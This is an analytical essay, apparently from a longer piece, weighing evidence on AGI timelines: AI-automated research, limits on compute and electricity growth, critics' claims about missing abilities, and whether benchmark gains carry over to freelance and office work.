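Christiano worries that machine learning could follow the same path as mathematics. BetaKit reports that he told a Toronto audience that the two fields are alike, but that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power. A computer can check a proof as soon as an agent writes it, whereas testing an idea for training a large model may take thousands of chips running for weeks. The comparison therefore works best for improvements that researchers can test in small experiments. However, AI companies have far more money and a stronger motive to automate their own research than they had to automate mathematics.

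The 22 researchers were extending trends like these when they wrote in September that AI might automate months-long research projects within two years. Naam reads OpenAI's internal data as showing that agents' success on real work improves much more slowly, which is a reason to doubt that the trends can be extended this way. But his figures depend on which tasks employees give to agents, and METR's come from tasks with clear answers.

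A doubled rate of progress doesn't prove that *d* is positive, because the model holds people and chips fixed, and Anthropic was adding chips as well as using more AI. A repeat of METR's measurement in late 2027 would be much more informative. If Anthropic's models were then improving three or four times as fast as before October 2025, without a matching increase in staff and chips, it would be hard to argue that harder problems cancel out the help from AI. If that multiple had stayed near two or fallen over several new models, people who expect an explosion within a year or two should expect it later.

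### Can computing power keep growing?

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", despite rapid growth so far. The world's total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI data in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year.

This growth would be difficult to sustain because of its cost. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. To keep the stock of computing power growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, spending on new chips would have to grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year, or about 30 over four years. A company that spent $100 billion in the first year would need to spend about $3 trillion four years later. Electricity poses the same problem, because even if chips also became 40% more efficient each year, their power supply would have to grow about 30-fold over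 the same period.

AI might help pay for its own development. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better systems earn more money, which buys more chips, which train better systems. They note that AI companies' revenue has typically tripled each year. But outside investors fund much of the companies' spending, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as customers' payments. This loop is also slower than the one through better algorithms, because people have to build data centres and power stations.

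Slower growth in computing power would slow progress but not stop it. If the computing power used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective each year, effective computing power grows 13.5-fold a year. Scores on Epoch's index have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of this quantity. If growth in computing power fell to twofold a year, effective computing power would grow sixfold, and scores would rise at about 69% of their old rate. If growth in computing power stopped, scores would rise at about 42% of that rate. These figures may be too optimistic, because researchers have so far found better algorithms while their supply of chips kept growing. With fewer new chips, they could run fewer experiments.

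Christiano sees "no evidence" that progress will slow within four years and thinks another ten years of progress reasonably likely. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the next year, but the company removed that part of the analysis too. This dispute therefore has little effect on a forecast for 2028 but a large effect on one for 2035, because if AGI hasn't arrived before the money or electricity runs short, it could take much longer. This is one reason a forecaster might sensibly give AGI both a good chance of arriving very soon and a fair chance of taking decades.

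To see who is right, people can watch the seven-month doubling time. If it lengthens to a year or more and capability scores also slow down, that would support Ord. If the scores keep rising at their old rate despite that, better algorithms must be making up for the missing chips, which would also be strong evidence that AI can speed up its own development.

### Do present methods lack something essential?

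More money and chips would not help much if current systems lacked an ability that training could not supply. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system needs an internal model of the physical world and can't get one from text alone. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that models don't learn on the job, so they don't retain what a user teaches them from one session to the next. Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable without a way to reason by explicit rules. He called the *AI 2027* scenario a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

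Earlier claims of this kind have a poor record. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that a language model could never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models soon answered such questions easily. He has also argued that small errors must accumulate until long outputs become useless. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time and could never recover from an error would finish a 10,000-step task less than once in 20,000 attempts. But agents can notice their mistakes and go back, which is how GPT-6.2 Astra could finish a simulated cyberattack that typically took it more than 15 hours. Marcus doubted in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that larger networks would bring general intelligence, and many of the abilities he and his opponents argued about appeared within a few years.

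These failures should make us cautious about any claim that AI will never do something, but they don't refute the critics completely. Developers also trained models to reason at length and, as Marcus recommended, connected them to tools that follow explicit rules, such as code runners and proof checkers. He could fairly say that the systems that succeeded were not the ones he had criticised. Some weaknesses also remain. Models still make things up, and agents rely on notes and stored histories instead of lasting memory.

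The missing ability also has to matter for the forecast. A system doesn't need to know how a wet glass feels to improve a training algorithm, so LeCun could be right about the physical world while AI research speeds up anyway. Learning on the job matters more, because a year-long research project depends on what people learned from its early failures. AI systems might even work out how to add the missing ability themselves, though someone who believes these systems lack the necessary judgement has no reason to expect this.

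A firm could test Karpathy's objection by giving an agent an unfamiliar bookkeeping job for six months and counting its errors each month, without retraining it or rewriting its instructions. A new human bookkeeper makes fewer mistakes as she gets to know the suppliers. If the agent improved as quickly from its own notes, the objection would be much weaker. If agents built on several more generations of models all stopped improving after the first week on the job, people who expect AGI soon would have good reason to reconsider.

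### Do test results carry over to messy work?

METR's finding of a twofold speed-up covers tasks that a computer can mark. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the speed-up is limited to such tasks. In what they call a narrow acceleration, AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, and those algorithms make it better still at that kind of work, while its ability to do most other jobs improves much more slowly. An AI company could then report extremely rapid progress in its research while the office firm still needed its bookkeeper. Experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore be looking at different kinds of work.

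The results on paid projects support this view. By July 2026, clients would have accepted only about 16% of the best agent's freelance work. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, said in January that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to come true, and that enormous real-world inertia would delay social change.

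The executives' answers are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't distinguish what AI can do from how slowly firms adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption even of very capable systems, so firms could report no effect for years after AI became able to do much of their work.

Tests can also understate ability. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been improving much faster than before, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Someone watching only the scores would have missed the most important change in the field. But mathematical results are unusually easy to check, so this success doesn't show that AI will make similar progress in work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

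New freelance projects would be a better guide than benchmark scores or productivity statistics. Suppose the leading models gain another 17 points on Epoch's index, as they did between GPT-5 and Astra. If clients who didn't know who had done the work then accepted more than half of the agents' projects, at a lower price than freelancers charge, it would be hard to argue that progress is limited to tidy problems. If clients still accepted only about a fifth, people who forecast AGI from benchmark trends would have to explain why such a large gain in scores had added so little useful work.
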